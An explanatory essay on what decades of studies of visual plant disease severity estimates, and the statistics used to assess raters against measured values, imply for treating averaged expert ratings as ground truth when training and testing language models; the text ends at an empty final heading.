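# What rater disagreement in plant pathology implies for expert feedback as ground truth in AI

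## How plant disease is rated and how expert feedback trains AI

Plant pathology is the study of plant diseases, and much of it depends on knowing how much disease a plant has. People usually estimate this by eye, for example by looking at a leaf and judging that about 15% of it is diseased. Since 1970 researchers have checked these estimates against measurements of the same leaves, so they know a fair amount about how far people misjudge, and in which direction.

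Companies that build AI also rely on people's judgement. They ask raters, some of them specialists such as psychiatrists, to judge the responses of a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude), and they use those judgements to train and test models. They usually have no known right answer to check the ratings against. When raters disagree, companies commonly average the ratings and treat the average as the right answer. The plant studies are relevant to that practice because they compare people's ratings with a known right answer.

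### Estimating severity by eye

Severity is the percentage of a plant surface that shows disease. If spots cover 6 square centimetres of a 40-square-centimetre leaf, the severity is 15%. Incidence is the percentage of plants or leaves with any disease, so a field where every leaf has one tiny spot has an incidence of 100% and a severity near zero. Some diseases, such as cassava mosaic disease and citrus greening, progress without leaving patches whose area can be added up, so pathologists grade them by description instead.

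*A phytopathometry glossary for the twenty-first century* (Bock, Pethybridge and colleagues, 2022) defines phytopathometry as the branch of plant pathology that estimates or measures disease. The work it lists as depending on phytopathometry covers most of the discipline, from yield-loss studies to breeding.

The plainest case is a treatment trial, in which researchers apply one treatment to some plots and a second treatment to others, estimate severity on a sample of leaves from each group, and compare the two averages with a statistical test. Bock, Gottwald and colleagues (2010) explain in *Some Consequences of Using the Horsfall-Barratt Scale for Hypothesis Testing* that the more the estimates vary, the more likely the test is to miss a real difference, so a fungicide that works can appear ineffective.

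Breeders also rely on severity ratings. The most durable resistance often comes from many genes with small effects, and to find them researchers rate large numbers of related plant lines and look for stretches of DNA associated with lower severity. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Poland and Nelson, 2011) noted that such studies had relied almost entirely on visual estimates. For the paper, 22 people rated 191 maize lines for northern leaf blight, a fungal disease that leaves long dead patches on the leaves. Severity ratings are also used to estimate harvest losses, and growers sometimes use them to decide whether to spray.

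Despite the stakes, raters estimate disease by eye because the alternatives have been worse, or at least less practical. *A novel method based on lesion expansion to assess plant disease severity* describes two old manual methods, one using graph paper and the other the weight of paper, as so slow and laborious that hardly anyone uses them. Remote sensing and near-infrared instruments are expensive. Ordinary cameras are cheap, but software works best with pictures taken in even light against a plain background. In a field there are shadows, glare and leaves that hide other leaves, all of which a person walking down the row can handle.

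### Measuring the same leaf

To check an estimate, researchers need the actual value, which is the severity they obtain by measurement. R4PDE's *Measuring foliar severity*, a chapter of an online textbook, goes through the procedure. The researcher scans or photographs the leaf against a contrasting background, then picks out small patches of colour that represent background, healthy tissue and diseased tissue. Software uses these patches to sort every pixel of the image into one of the three classes. What remains is a division:

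$$\text{severity} = \frac{A_{\text{diseased}}}{A_{\text{total}}} \times 100$$

where both areas are counts of pixels and the total leaves out the background. *Wheat Spike Blast Image Classification Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* uses the same formula and follows a convention that is worth keeping: a number that a person gives by eye is an "estimate", and a number from image analysis is a "measurement".

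Measurements still contain some human judgement, because someone chose the colour patches. R4PDE compares results from two programs for ten soybean leaves with rust. One leaf measured 29.2% in the first program and 24% in the second, and another measured 7.0% and 10%. Agreement across all ten leaves was nearly perfect (0.994 on Lin's concordance coefficient, where 1 is perfect), but this method does not give the actual value to the nearest percent.

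In a larger comparison, *Measuring plant disease severity in R* (Olivoto, Andrade and Del Ponte, 2022) tested one of those programs on 249 images covering six diseases. Three people each prepared their own colour patches, which the researchers pooled. For five of the diseases, agreement with other software was above 0.98. For a bacterial disease of tobacco, agreement was 0.49, perhaps because diseased and healthy tobacco tissue look so alike.

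Researchers must also decide what counts as diseased before they measure severity. Citrus canker produces both dead and yellowed tissue. Bock, Parker and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Assessment of Citrus Canker Foliar Symptoms*, measured the dead area alone and then the dead and yellow areas together, so each leaf had two correct values for actual severity. Even a rater with good eyesight will look inaccurate if he or she estimates one and is scored against the other.

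### From Cobb's diagrams to measured error

In 1892 Nathan Cobb published the first tool for rating disease severity, a set of diagrams of cereal rust showing 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the surface affected. Raters matched each leaf to one of these pictures, which pathologists now call standard area diagrams. Others reworked Cobb's scale (a 1922 version relabelled 37% of the surface as 100% infection) or invented new ones, such as the 12-class Horsfall-Barratt scale of 1945. The designers assumed that these tools made ratings accurate, and for a long time nobody tested whether they did.

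Pressure to improve came in the mid-1960s, when the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization wanted standard methods for calculating crop losses. These required different raters to give the same plant the same number. Still, the old assumption lasted a while. When Clive James, a researcher at Canada's Department of Agriculture, published diagrams for 19 diseases in 1971, he measured the drawings with a drum scanner connected to a computer but did not measure how well people rated with them.

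In a study Jürgen Kranz published in 1970, 200 raters estimated severity on 25 model leaves with stylised disease. Kranz reported the lowest and highest estimate for each leaf and the size of the errors, which grew as severity rose to about 50% and then shrank. Later researchers did the same with scanned images of real leaves.

In the citrus canker study, Bock and colleagues had 28 people rate 200 leaf images and compared every estimate with the measured diseased area. On leaves with less than 8% of their area affected, nearly all the errors were overestimates. The worst were around 600%, equivalent to rating a leaf with 1% disease at 7%. The ratings alone would not have shown this, because raters who all overestimate can still agree closely with one another.

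Pathologists used diagrams like Cobb's for more than a century before anyone published a comparison of raters working with and without them. The first comparison appeared in a conference abstract in 1998, and the first full paper in 2000.

### From a judgement to a reward signal

AI developers turned to human judgement because nobody could write a formula for a good answer, although people can often recognise one. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) outlines the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

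Training on expert feedback begins with a language model writing several outputs for the same request, which raters then judge. In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two outputs and says which is better. Raters can also score each output, perhaps from 1 to 5, or judge it against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

Training takes far more scores than people could supply by hand, so the next step is to build a stand-in for the raters. One kind is a reward model, a network that developers train on the raters' judgements until it can score new outputs by itself. In the usual version, the reward model gives output $y$ a single number $r(x,y)$, where $x$ is the request, and developers adjust the network until the formula

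$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

predicts the raters' choices as well as possible. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. A lead of 2 points means about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to every score would change none of the predictions. This makes a reward unlike a severity. A leaf at 0% has no visible disease and a leaf at 20% has twice the diseased share of a leaf at 10%, whereas a reward of zero means nothing in particular and a reward of 20 is not twice as good as a reward of 10.

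The other kind of stand-in is an AI judge, an existing language model that scores outputs according to written instructions. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) treats the reward model and the AI judge as two ways to approximate the quality of an answer, and uses rubrics for both.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for a given request, each covering something like correctness or safety, sometimes with descriptions of better and worse performance. It also points out that a rubric is ordinary text, so vague wording affects the training. *Many Voices, One Reward* uses a stricter version, in which each criterion has a weight and is a statement that is either true of the answer or not, such as "The answer cites the correct theorem". If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the judge simply adds up the weights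 of those met, an answer that meets the first and last earns 4 points out of 6.

During the training itself, the language model writes answers, the reward model or AI judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process runs repeatedly, so the raters' standard, along with any mistakes in it, shapes many answers that no rater has read.

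In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), experts curated the criteria for judging answers but took no part once training began. One of Google's Gemini models judged whether each answer met the criteria. The experiment used 402 requests, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria, and a fifth of the requests were kept aside for testing. Fifty training steps cost about $12 in judging fees. After training, 30 of the 81 test answers met every criterion according to Gemini, up from 21, and the answers were a third shorter. Most of the gain was in style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts stayed unmet. A check with a different judge pointed the same way but was inconclusive.

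Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Jafari and colleagues cite work in which around 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. With so few examples, one expert's habits can affect the model considerably.

The same kinds of judgement also serve as test labels. Developers of a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, may collect human ratings and count a model's answer as right when it matches them. Safety classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard, which sorts text into safe and unsafe, also learn from human labels. If the same sort of rater supplies both the training data and the test labels, a model that learns the raters' shared mistakes will score higher for repeating them.

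### What "ground truth" claims

Plant pathology and AI use the term "ground truth" with slightly different meanings. In remote sensing of crops, it is the actual value against which researchers check what a sensor recorded. Under this definition, a leaf has a certain disease severity no matter who looks at it.

Plant scientists do not always hold to this. In *Contour-Based Detection and Quantification of Tar Spot Stromata Using Red-Green-Blue (RGB) Imagery*, two experienced raters clicked on every black fungal spot they could see in 1,130 small image squares of maize leaf. Their counts were the "ground truth" for testing the researchers' software.

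Ground truth in AI is usually of that second sort. According to Jafari and colleagues, learning from human feedback rests on the assumption that expert judgements, once suitably combined, are valid ground truth. They add that most of the major papers on the method do not report how well the raters agreed.

The main difference between the fields is whether someone can settle a dispute by measurement. If two people disagree about how much of a leaf is diseased, a third can scan it. Jafari and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI-written replies to invented messages about mental health, and the three agreed poorly. No laboratory test can settle which psychiatrist was closest to the right rating, and there may be no right rating. The effects of such a reply may take months to appear, and the same words can help one person and harm another. For some other AI outputs, developers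 have a check much closer to a leaf scan, because a computer can run a piece of code or verify a formal proof.

No published study appears to have tested whether the errors people make when rating leaves also occur when experts rate AI outputs. Applying the plant findings to AI is therefore an inference, and some findings seem more likely to carry over than others. Raters in the citrus study tended to round to the nearest 5 or 10% once severity passed 10%, and people might do the same on any long numerical scale. The tendency to overestimate severity when a leaf has many spots could be purely visual, so it may not carry over.

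It also matters who did the rating. Poland and Nelson drew their 22 volunteers from undergraduates, graduate students and faculty at Cornell University, and some had never rated a plant disease before. They did not measure the actual severity, so their results can show how repeatable the ratings were but not how accurate. Of the 28 raters in the citrus study, five were experienced plant pathologists and 23 had no experience of rating disease. The pathologists' estimates of diseased area varied less than the novices', so a single figure for all 28 would understate the experts' precision.

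## Measuring a rater's bias, precision and agreement

If a person rates every leaf 8 points too high, subtracting 8 corrects all of the estimates once someone notices the error. No such correction works for a person who is 8 points too high on one leaf and 8 points too low on the next. Plant pathologists measure these two problems, bias and imprecision, with different statistics, most of which require the actual severity of disease on each leaf. AI developers rarely have an equivalent to actual severity, so they can usually calculate only the statistics that don't require it.

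### Kinds of error

Bias is a tendency to err in one direction. Constant bias is the same size at every level of disease, as when a rater always adds 8 percentage points. Proportional bias grows or shrinks with the actual value, so a rater who overestimates by half turns 2% into 3% and 60% into 90%. Plant pathologists usually call proportional bias "systematic bias", which is confusing because constant bias is also systematic.

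Item-dependent bias comes from a feature other than the one the rater is judging. If two leaves have the same diseased area but a rater scores the one with more spots higher, the number of spots is biasing the rating. When people rate AI outputs, the length of the answer could bias ratings in the same way.

Precision is how little a rater's estimates scatter. R4PDE's *Reliability and accuracy*, another chapter of the online textbook, compares a rater to an archer, whose arrows can land close together but well to one side of the bull's-eye. Estimates like these are precise but not accurate, because accuracy means being close to the actual value.

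Reliability is the extent to which ratings repeat. Inter-rater reliability is how closely different people's ratings of the same leaves agree, and intra-rater reliability is how closely one person's repeated ratings of the same leaves agree. Researchers can calculate both without knowing the actual severity, which makes reliability easier to measure than accuracy but means it can't show whether ratings are accurate. Bardsley and Ngugi (2013), in *Reliability and accuracy of visual methods to quantify severity*, had three groups with different amounts of experience rate peach and nectarine leaves with bacterial spot. Experience and natural ability affected accuracy more than reliability, so checking only reliability would have led researchers to underestimate how much the raters differed in skill.

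### Reading a regression line

To see what kind of errors a rater makes, researchers plot the estimates against the actual values and fit a straight line:

$$\text{estimate} = a + b \times \text{actual value}$$

A perfect rater has an intercept $a$ of 0, a slope $b$ of 1 and no scatter around the line. Constant bias changes the intercept, and proportional bias changes the slope. Plant pathologists measure precision with the correlation coefficient, $r$, which shows how tightly the points follow the line. A rater can have both kinds of bias at once. For example, a rater with an intercept of 4 and a slope of 0.8 would rate a leaf with 5% disease at 8%, a leaf with 20% at 20% and a leaf with 60% at 52%.

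The same method can compare raters with one another. Nutter, Gleason and colleagues (1993), in *Assessing the Accuracy, Intra-rater Repeatability, and Inter-rater Reliability of Disease Assessment Systems*, had four people estimate dollar spot, a fungal disease of turf grass, and re-estimate the same patches 24 hours later. Between each person's two sets of estimates, $R^2$ (the square of the correlation) ranged from 83.4% to 93.1%. The researchers also fitted a line for each of the six pairs of raters. All six slopes differed significantly from 1, but only two of the six intercepts differed significantly from 0, so the raters differed mainly in how much they raised their ratings as disease increased.

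Slopes between two raters need care because random error in the ratings on the horizontal axis flattens the line, even if neither rater is biased. If the two sets of ratings are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.95, the slope will also be 0.95. The flattening is less of a problem when the horizontal axis shows measured severity, which has much less random error.

The equation above has no term for item-dependent bias. To test for it, researchers add the suspected feature as another term and check whether it helps predict the estimates after accounting for actual severity. This only works for features that someone recorded.

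### Lin's concordance coefficient

The trouble with $r$ is that it measures closeness to whichever straight line fits best. A rater who always adds 8 points, or always doubles the actual value, has an $r$ of 1. Lin's concordance coefficient measures closeness to one particular line, the one where the estimate equals the actual value:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{y}-\bar{x})^2}$$

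Here $x$ stands for the actual values and $y$ for the estimates, $s_{xy}$ is their covariance, and $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their variances. The last term in the denominator is the squared difference between the two means, so a rater whose average is too high or too low gets a lower score.

The covariance equals $r s_x s_y$. If we substitute that and divide the top and bottom by $s_x s_y$, the coefficient splits into two parts:

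$$\rho_c = r \times \frac{2}{v + \frac{1}{v} + u^2}, \qquad v = \frac{s_y}{s_x}, \qquad u = \frac{\bar{y}-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{s_x s_y}}$$

The fraction is a bias factor, which the statistics software company MedCalc writes as $C_b$ in its manual. It equals 1 when the estimates have the same mean and spread as the actual values, and is smaller otherwise. The concordance correlation coefficient therefore cannot exceed the absolute value of $r$, as NCSS's *Lin's Concordance Correlation Coefficient* points out.

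An example with five invented leaves shows how the coefficient behaves.

| Leaf | Actual value | Rater A | A's error | Rater B | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | +8 | 5 | +3 |
| 2 | 5 | 13 | +8 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | 10 | 18 | +8 | 16 | +6 |
| 4 | 30 | 38 | +8 | 22 | −8 |
| 5 | 60 | 68 | +8 | 62 | +2 |

Rater A has a constant bias of 8 points and perfect precision, so $r$ is 1. The variance of the actual values is 467.84 (dividing by the number of leaves, as Lin did), and A's estimates have the same variance. Lin's coefficient is therefore

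$$\frac{2 \times 467.84}{467.84 + 467.84 + 8^2} = 0.94$$

Rater B's errors add up to zero, so B has no bias on average, but the estimates scatter. Their variance is 464.64 and their covariance with the actual values is 454.04, which gives

$$\frac{2 \times 454.04}{467.84 + 464.64 + 0} = 0.97$$

B is the better rater by this measure, and probably also for estimating crop losses, unless someone had discovered A's bias and subtracted it. But A puts all ten pairs of leaves in the right order, while B gets nine right, because B rates leaf 1 as more diseased than leaf 2. A is therefore better for a task that uses only the order, such as saying which of two AI outputs is better. A constant bias cancels out when the same person judges both outputs, but an item-dependent bias remains, so a rater who favours long answers will favour the longer one.

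If a third rater, C, has the same bias as A and gives exactly the same numbers, A and C agree perfectly by any statistic, but all their ratings are wrong. B disagrees with both, so B would look like the weak rater if nobody had measured the leaves. Averaging all three raters' scores would give results 5.3 points too high.

Real raters can differ in the same way. R4PDE's chapter gives four people's estimates of rust severity on 20 soybean leaves, along with severities measured by image analysis. The average errors below are calculated from those figures.

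| Rater | Average error (points) | $r$ | Bias factor | Lin's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | −6.4 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| R2 | −0.7 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| R3 | −1.8 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| R4 | −5.4 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

R1 was the most precise of the four but rated the leaves much too low. R2 was nearly right on average but erratic, for example rating one leaf 53% and another 6.8% when both measured 26%. R3 had the highest coefficient despite being neither the most precise nor the least biased.

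R2's ratings also show that the bias factor does not completely separate bias from scatter. R2's estimates were 1.6 times as spread out as the actual values, but the slope of R2's regression line is about 0.94, close to the ideal, so most of the extra spread is random error rather than proportional bias. It is safer to look at the intercept, the slope and a plot of the errors before trying to correct somebody's ratings.

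### Agreement without actual values

When there are no actual values, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. The Wiley Encyclopedia of Clinical Trials (2008) describes it as the variation between subjects divided by the total variation. For several raters who all rate the same items, it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

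The rater term in the denominator is the variation from some people giving higher ratings than others. An ICC with this term measures absolute agreement. Another version leaves the term out and measures consistency, meaning whether raters place the items in the same relative positions. If rater A from the five-leaf example were paired with someone who gave the exact values, their ICC would be 1 for consistency and 0.95 for absolute agreement.

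The gap between consistency and absolute agreement can be far larger in practice. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared four AI judges with human experts who had rated the same responses. For empathy and helpfulness, the ICC ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 for consistency but from 0.29 to 0.74 for absolute agreement. The judges might be usable for ranking responses by empathy, although the confidence intervals were wide. They would be poor at deciding whether a response reached some minimum score.

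An ICC can also describe either one person's rating or the average of several people's, and the two can differ enough to mislead. For the four soybean raters, the ICC was 0.65 for a single rater and 0.88 for the average of all four. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), in which 15 experts rated simulated counselling conversations, the overall score had an ICC of 0.25 for one expert and 0.84 for the average. The 0.84 is approximate because each conversation had between 8 and 10 raters. An average can also have a high ICC and still be inaccurate, as with the four soybean raters, whose combined estimate was 3.6 points too low.

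For ratings that are categories, such as "safe" and "unsafe", researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of items on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it can handle any number of raters, missing ratings, and numerical or ordered scales. Like the ICC, both statistics measure agreement rather than accuracy, unless one of the "raters" is a set of known answers.

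### Errors people make when estimating severity

People differ most over leaves with a moderate amount of disease. In Kranz's study of model leaves and other studies from the 1970s, the standard deviation of the estimates was generally greatest between about 18% and 62% severity. Later studies of real diseases found the same pattern, including one in which 37 people rated 50 leaves with soybean rust. This may be partly because people have little room to disagree about a leaf that is almost entirely healthy or dead.

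At low severities, the errors are smaller in percentage points but large relative to the amount of disease, and they are usually overestimates, as in the citrus canker study. In *Illusions in Visual Assessment of Stagonospora Leaf Spot of Orchardgrass*, Sherwood, Berg and colleagues (1983) asked ten experienced scorers to match diseased grass leaves to published diagrams. They measured the actual diseased area by weighing paper replicas made from photographs of the leaves. Nine of the ten scorers usually overestimated, and on the leaves with the least disease, the estimates were often two or three times the actual area.

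A different group, Bock, Wood and colleagues (2013), found much the same on pecans in *The Effect of Horsfall-Barratt Category Size on the Accuracy and Reliability*. They had people rate two sets of 38 images of pecan fruit with scab, a disease that causes dark spots. Some raters were teenagers who had never rated a disease, and others had more than 15 years' experience. On the images with 6% disease or less, 17 of the 20 sets of estimates averaged above the measured mean. One novice averaged 16.6% on images with a measured mean of 3.6%, and one experienced rater averaged 13.9% on the same images.

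In *Effects of rater bias and assessment method on disease severity estimation*, Chiang, Bock and colleagues (2015) discuss how the limits of the percentage scale, rather than raters' eyesight, could bias estimates. Nobody can give a leaf less than 0%, so on a leaf with 2% disease there is almost no room to guess too low and plenty to guess too high. The same reasoning predicts underestimates near 100%. In their data on 957 wheat leaves, two of the four raters tended to overestimate in general but underestimate on the most diseased leaves.

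If this explanation is right, it should apply to any scale with fixed ends. Raters who score AI answers from 1 to 5 can only be too harsh on a perfect answer and too generous on a terrible one, so random mistakes would make the best and worst answers look more alike than they are. But random mistakes cannot fully explain the errors on leaves, because they should also produce some underestimates near zero, and nine out of ten scorers in the orchardgrass study tended to err in the same direction.

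Some raters underestimate disease. All four of R4PDE's soybean raters gave estimates that were too low on average, on leaves with no more than 29% disease, and one of the four wheat raters also tended to underestimate. It would therefore be a mistake to correct everyone's estimates downwards without first checking each rater's bias.

The number of spots also affects scores. Sherwood and colleagues found that when two orchardgrass leaves had equal diseased areas, the one with more and smaller spots usually got the higher score. In their regression analysis, the number of spots increased overestimation for five of the ten scorers, so even this well-known illusion did not show up clearly in everyone. It is the best example of item-dependent bias in plant ratings because the researchers knew the actual diseased area and could show that the higher scores did not reflect more disease.

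The citrus raters' habit of rounding is common too. Bock, Barbedo and colleagues (2020) report it from several studies in *From visual estimates to fully automated sensor-based measurements of plant disease severity* and call the preferred values "knots". Rounding to the nearest 10 adds an error of at most 5 percentage points, which is smaller than many of the errors above, but it also produces ties. Leaves with 26% and 34% disease are both rated 30%, so the rating no longer shows which was worse.

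One person's ratings can also drift. Parker, Shaw and Royle (1995), in *The reliability of visual estimates of disease severity on cereal leaves*, compared estimates with measurements from tracings of the leaves and found that the estimates varied considerably over short periods. Even after averaging, the estimates were well away from the actual severities, so random scatter was only part of the error.

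### Why a narrow range lowers agreement

All the agreement statistics depend on which items the raters happen to rate. Take only the three leaves with the least disease from the five-leaf example, with actual values of 2, 5 and 10. Rater A still adds exactly 8 points to each, but Lin's coefficient falls from 0.94 to 0.25. The variance of the actual values has dropped from 467.84 to 10.9, while the penalty for the difference in means is still 64:

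$$\frac{2 \times 10.9}{10.9 + 10.9 + 64} = 0.25$$

Random scatter has a similar effect. If an unbiased rater's errors had a standard deviation of 3 points at every severity, the coefficient would be 0.99 for leaves spread evenly from 0 to 100%, but about 0.65 for leaves spread evenly across a single 10-point band.

El Jarroudi, Kouadio and colleagues (2015), in *A comparison between visual estimates and image analysis measurements*, found this with real leaves. Four people estimated the severity of Septoria leaf blotch, a fungal disease, on winter wheat. Chiang and colleagues used the same leaves and raters. Over the full range of 0 to 100%, Lin's coefficient was between 0.92 and 0.99 for every rater. When the researchers divided the leaves into 10-point bands by actual severity, it ranged from −0.12 to 0.99. A negative coefficient means that, within that band, the rater tended to give lower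 estimates to leaves with more disease.

A conference abstract about the same work, *Disease severity assessment in epidemiological studies* (2014), reports correlations of 0.970 to 0.992 between pairs of raters over the full range. Yet two of these raters tended to overestimate and one tended to underestimate. The leaves ranged from almost no disease to almost complete destruction, so nearly anyone could put them in roughly the right order, and correlation does not account for bias.

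In the pecan study, the experienced raters' average coefficient on one set of images was 0.28 for severities up to 6%, 0.57 from 6% to 25%, and 0.78 from 25% to 75%. But their errors in percentage points were smallest on the images with the least disease. The actual severities of those images had a standard deviation of only 1.3 points, so even a small error was large compared with the differences between images. Bock and colleagues conclude that researchers should test raters over the full range of severity, because otherwise errors at low severity can have too much influence on the result.

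That is sensible advice for describing a rater's general ability, but following it can overstate how well the rater will do a particular job. A researcher comparing two fungicides that both keep disease under 10% needs raters who can tell 3% from 7%, and a coefficient of 0.98 over the full range is little evidence that they can. It is better to report the coefficient for both the full range and the range the raters will work in, along with the average error in points. A very accurate rater can still do well on limited samples. *Disease severity estimates* reports the coefficient for individual assessment dates in wheat with the same disease. One rater scored between 0.986 and 0.999, while two others ranged from 0.205 to 0.936.

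AI developers are likely to run into this problem as models improve. Raters who agree well on a mixture of excellent and useless answers may agree poorly when all the answers are fairly good, even though they haven't become worse at rating. A developer could also make a rating project look more reliable by including some obviously terrible answers.

Kappa has a similar problem when nearly everything falls into one category. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI models use a person's stored preferences at the right times, two people checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0 because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%. On another question, where both answers were common, agreement was 99.25% and kappa was 0.985. One rejected pair was too little evidence to tell whether the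 two people could agree about which pairs to reject, so the kappa of 0 does not show that they were guessing.

### How much agreement is enough?

Plant pathologists often consider a rater accurate if their Lin's coefficient reaches about 0.90. This threshold comes mostly from how raters performed in past studies. According to the 2020 review by Bock and colleagues, raters often exceed 0.90 with standard area diagrams and are often below 0.85 without them. So 0.90 is roughly what a competent rater can achieve with a good visual aid, and nobody derived it from how much error a fungicide trial or a yield-loss study can tolerate.

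Statisticians also disagree about how to label such a value. The review cites one authority who considers 0.90 excellent, but on the scale that MedCalc takes from a 2005 work by McBride, values below 0.90 are poor, 0.90 to 0.95 is moderate, and only values above 0.95 are substantial. Rater A's 0.94 would be excellent by the first standard and moderate by the second.

More seriously, a single threshold ignores the range of the items and the purpose of the ratings. Rater A passes at 0.94 despite reporting 10% disease on a leaf with 2%, but fails badly on the three least diseased leaves. Limits can instead be set in percentage points. In a 1994 study of raters, Newton and Hackett counted estimates between 7.5% and 12.5% as accurate for a leaf with 10% disease, and estimates between 25% and 35% as accurate for a leaf with 30%. These limits are also somewhat arbitrary, but a breeder or grower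 can judge whether an error of that size would matter.

AI projects should not apply the 0.90 figure to the ICC, kappa or alpha, because these measure different things. Jafari and colleagues, for example, used 0.40 as the upper limit for a "poor" ICC, and their three psychiatrists had a pooled ICC of 0.27.

### What an AI project can calculate

A project with a reference set (items with known right answers) can calculate nearly everything in this section. For numerical answers, this includes each rater's intercept, slope, average error and Lin's coefficient. For categories, it includes how often each rater is right and which mistakes they make.

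*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) shows why it is worth checking raters against known answers even when they agree. Entity alignment means deciding whether records in two databases refer to the same thing. The paper's two authors independently scored 102 pairs of records, then compared their scores with the known answers. They correctly gave high scores to all the matching pairs, but low scores to only 82.7% of the non-matching pairs. Yet they agreed more on the non-matching pairs, with a kappa of 0.89 compared with 0.73 for the matching pairs.

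For many kinds of AI output, a developer can only build a reference set from other people's opinions. The same formulas still work, but they then measure agreement with those people. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of language ability, AI judges gave scores that were on average 0.21 points lower than those of human raters. The difference was zero for languages with little training text, and between 0.29 and 0.35 points for languages with more. Item-dependent bias would produce this pattern, but nobody knows whether the judges were too harsh on the better-resourced languages or the human raters were too generous.

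Without a reference set, a project can still give raters some of the same items twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to choose between the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. Across 75 comparisons, they preferred the same response 68% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from random choice.

A rough calculation shows what 68% implies. Suppose each person has a settled preference for every pair and expresses it correctly with probability $p$, independently each time. The two answers match if both are correct or both are mistaken:

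$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.68$$

The solution is $p = 0.8$. On that assumption, one judgement in five goes against the person's own settled preference, and a reward model that had learned those preferences perfectly would still fail to match a fifth of the recorded choices. With only 75 comparisons, the true figure could be much higher or lower. The researchers found that consistency was low when people had originally called one response only "slightly better", so they tested their models only on the "much better" choices.

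Repeated items do not reveal bias, however. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a project about how robots should behave around people, had participants judge the same 20 scenarios twice and gave more weight to those whose answers changed less. That makes sense for reducing careless answers in a project that was trying to preserve differences in people's preferences. In a task with right answers, the same method would give full weight to rater A, who makes the same 8-point error every time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also uses inconsistency as a warning sign that a recorded preference may not be genuine.

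A project without known answers or repeated items can still look for rounding in the distribution of scores and test whether scores rise with answer length or some other feature. A rise would not prove bias, because longer answers may sometimes be better. If several people rated the same items, the project can also calculate the ICC or alpha and compare the raters' averages.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) did this with four raters and 449 items, each covering one model on one day. On the main outcome, the stage of recognition a model had reached, alpha was 0.76 and the ICC for a single rater was 0.82. One rater averaged 2.47, while the others averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. That rater's weighted kappa with each of the others was about 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 among the other three. The researchers used the median rating, which limits the influence of one unusual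 rater. But the three who agreed could have shared a bias, as A and C do in the five-leaf example, or the fourth rater could have applied a different standard for what counts as recognition.

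## Telling rating errors from disagreements about standards

The unusual rater in the study of escalating delusions may have been careless, or may have had a different idea of what counts as recognising a delusion. The difference matters because collecting more ratings averages out careless mistakes but doesn't settle what the raters should have been rating. This problem is easier for plant pathologists because they can usually measure the leaf, though they must first decide what to measure.

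### Reference values for plant disease

The best reference for a severity estimate is a measurement of the diseased area. Without one, researchers sometimes use an expert's estimate. O'Brien and van Bruggen (1992) did this when they compared three scales for rating corky root, a disease of lettuce, and concluded that no scale was the most accurate overall. But the expert may be biased. If the expert overestimates small amounts of disease, as most people do, a rater with the same habit will look accurate and a better rater will seem to rate too low.

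Researchers can also measure something related to severity, such as the amount of fungus in the plant. Jackson and colleagues (2007) used fungal DNA to measure this while mapping genes that protect oats from crown rust. Genetic differences accounted for 64% of the variation in fungal DNA, 52% of the variation in severity measured by image analysis, and 41% of the variation in visual estimates. The visual estimates were probably the noisiest of the three. But fungal DNA and diseased area are different quantities, so the comparison can't show how many percentage points the raters were off by.

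Pathologists grade some diseases, such as cassava mosaic disease, by description. Two graders who disagree can reread the description or look at the plant again, but they can't settle the grade with a scan, as they could if they were estimating the area of leaf spots. Most expert feedback on AI is more like grading by description.

### Deciding where disease begins

Image analysis also produces errors. Software can misclassify shadows, leaf veins and dirt as disease, and glare can hide real symptoms. Settings that work on one set of photographs often fail on another with different lighting. Researchers can reduce most of these errors by flattening the leaves and controlling the light.

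A harder problem is that many symptoms have no sharp edge. A dead spot may have a yellow ring that fades into green, and a person has to decide where the disease stops, because the software sorts pixels according to examples that a person gave it. Some researchers have even used visual estimates to check the image analysis, rather than the reverse.

Suppose 10% of a leaf is dead and another 15% is yellow. A rater who counts only dead tissue will estimate 10%, and a rater who counts both will estimate 25%. Both are right by their own definitions, but their average, 17.5%, matches neither. Asking a hundred more people would only move the average towards the more common definition.

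Measuring both areas, as Bock and colleagues did in the citrus canker study, avoids this problem. But measurement can settle a dispute about severity only after someone has defined severity. For leaves, the definition is usually easy to agree on.

### Reference values for AI outputs

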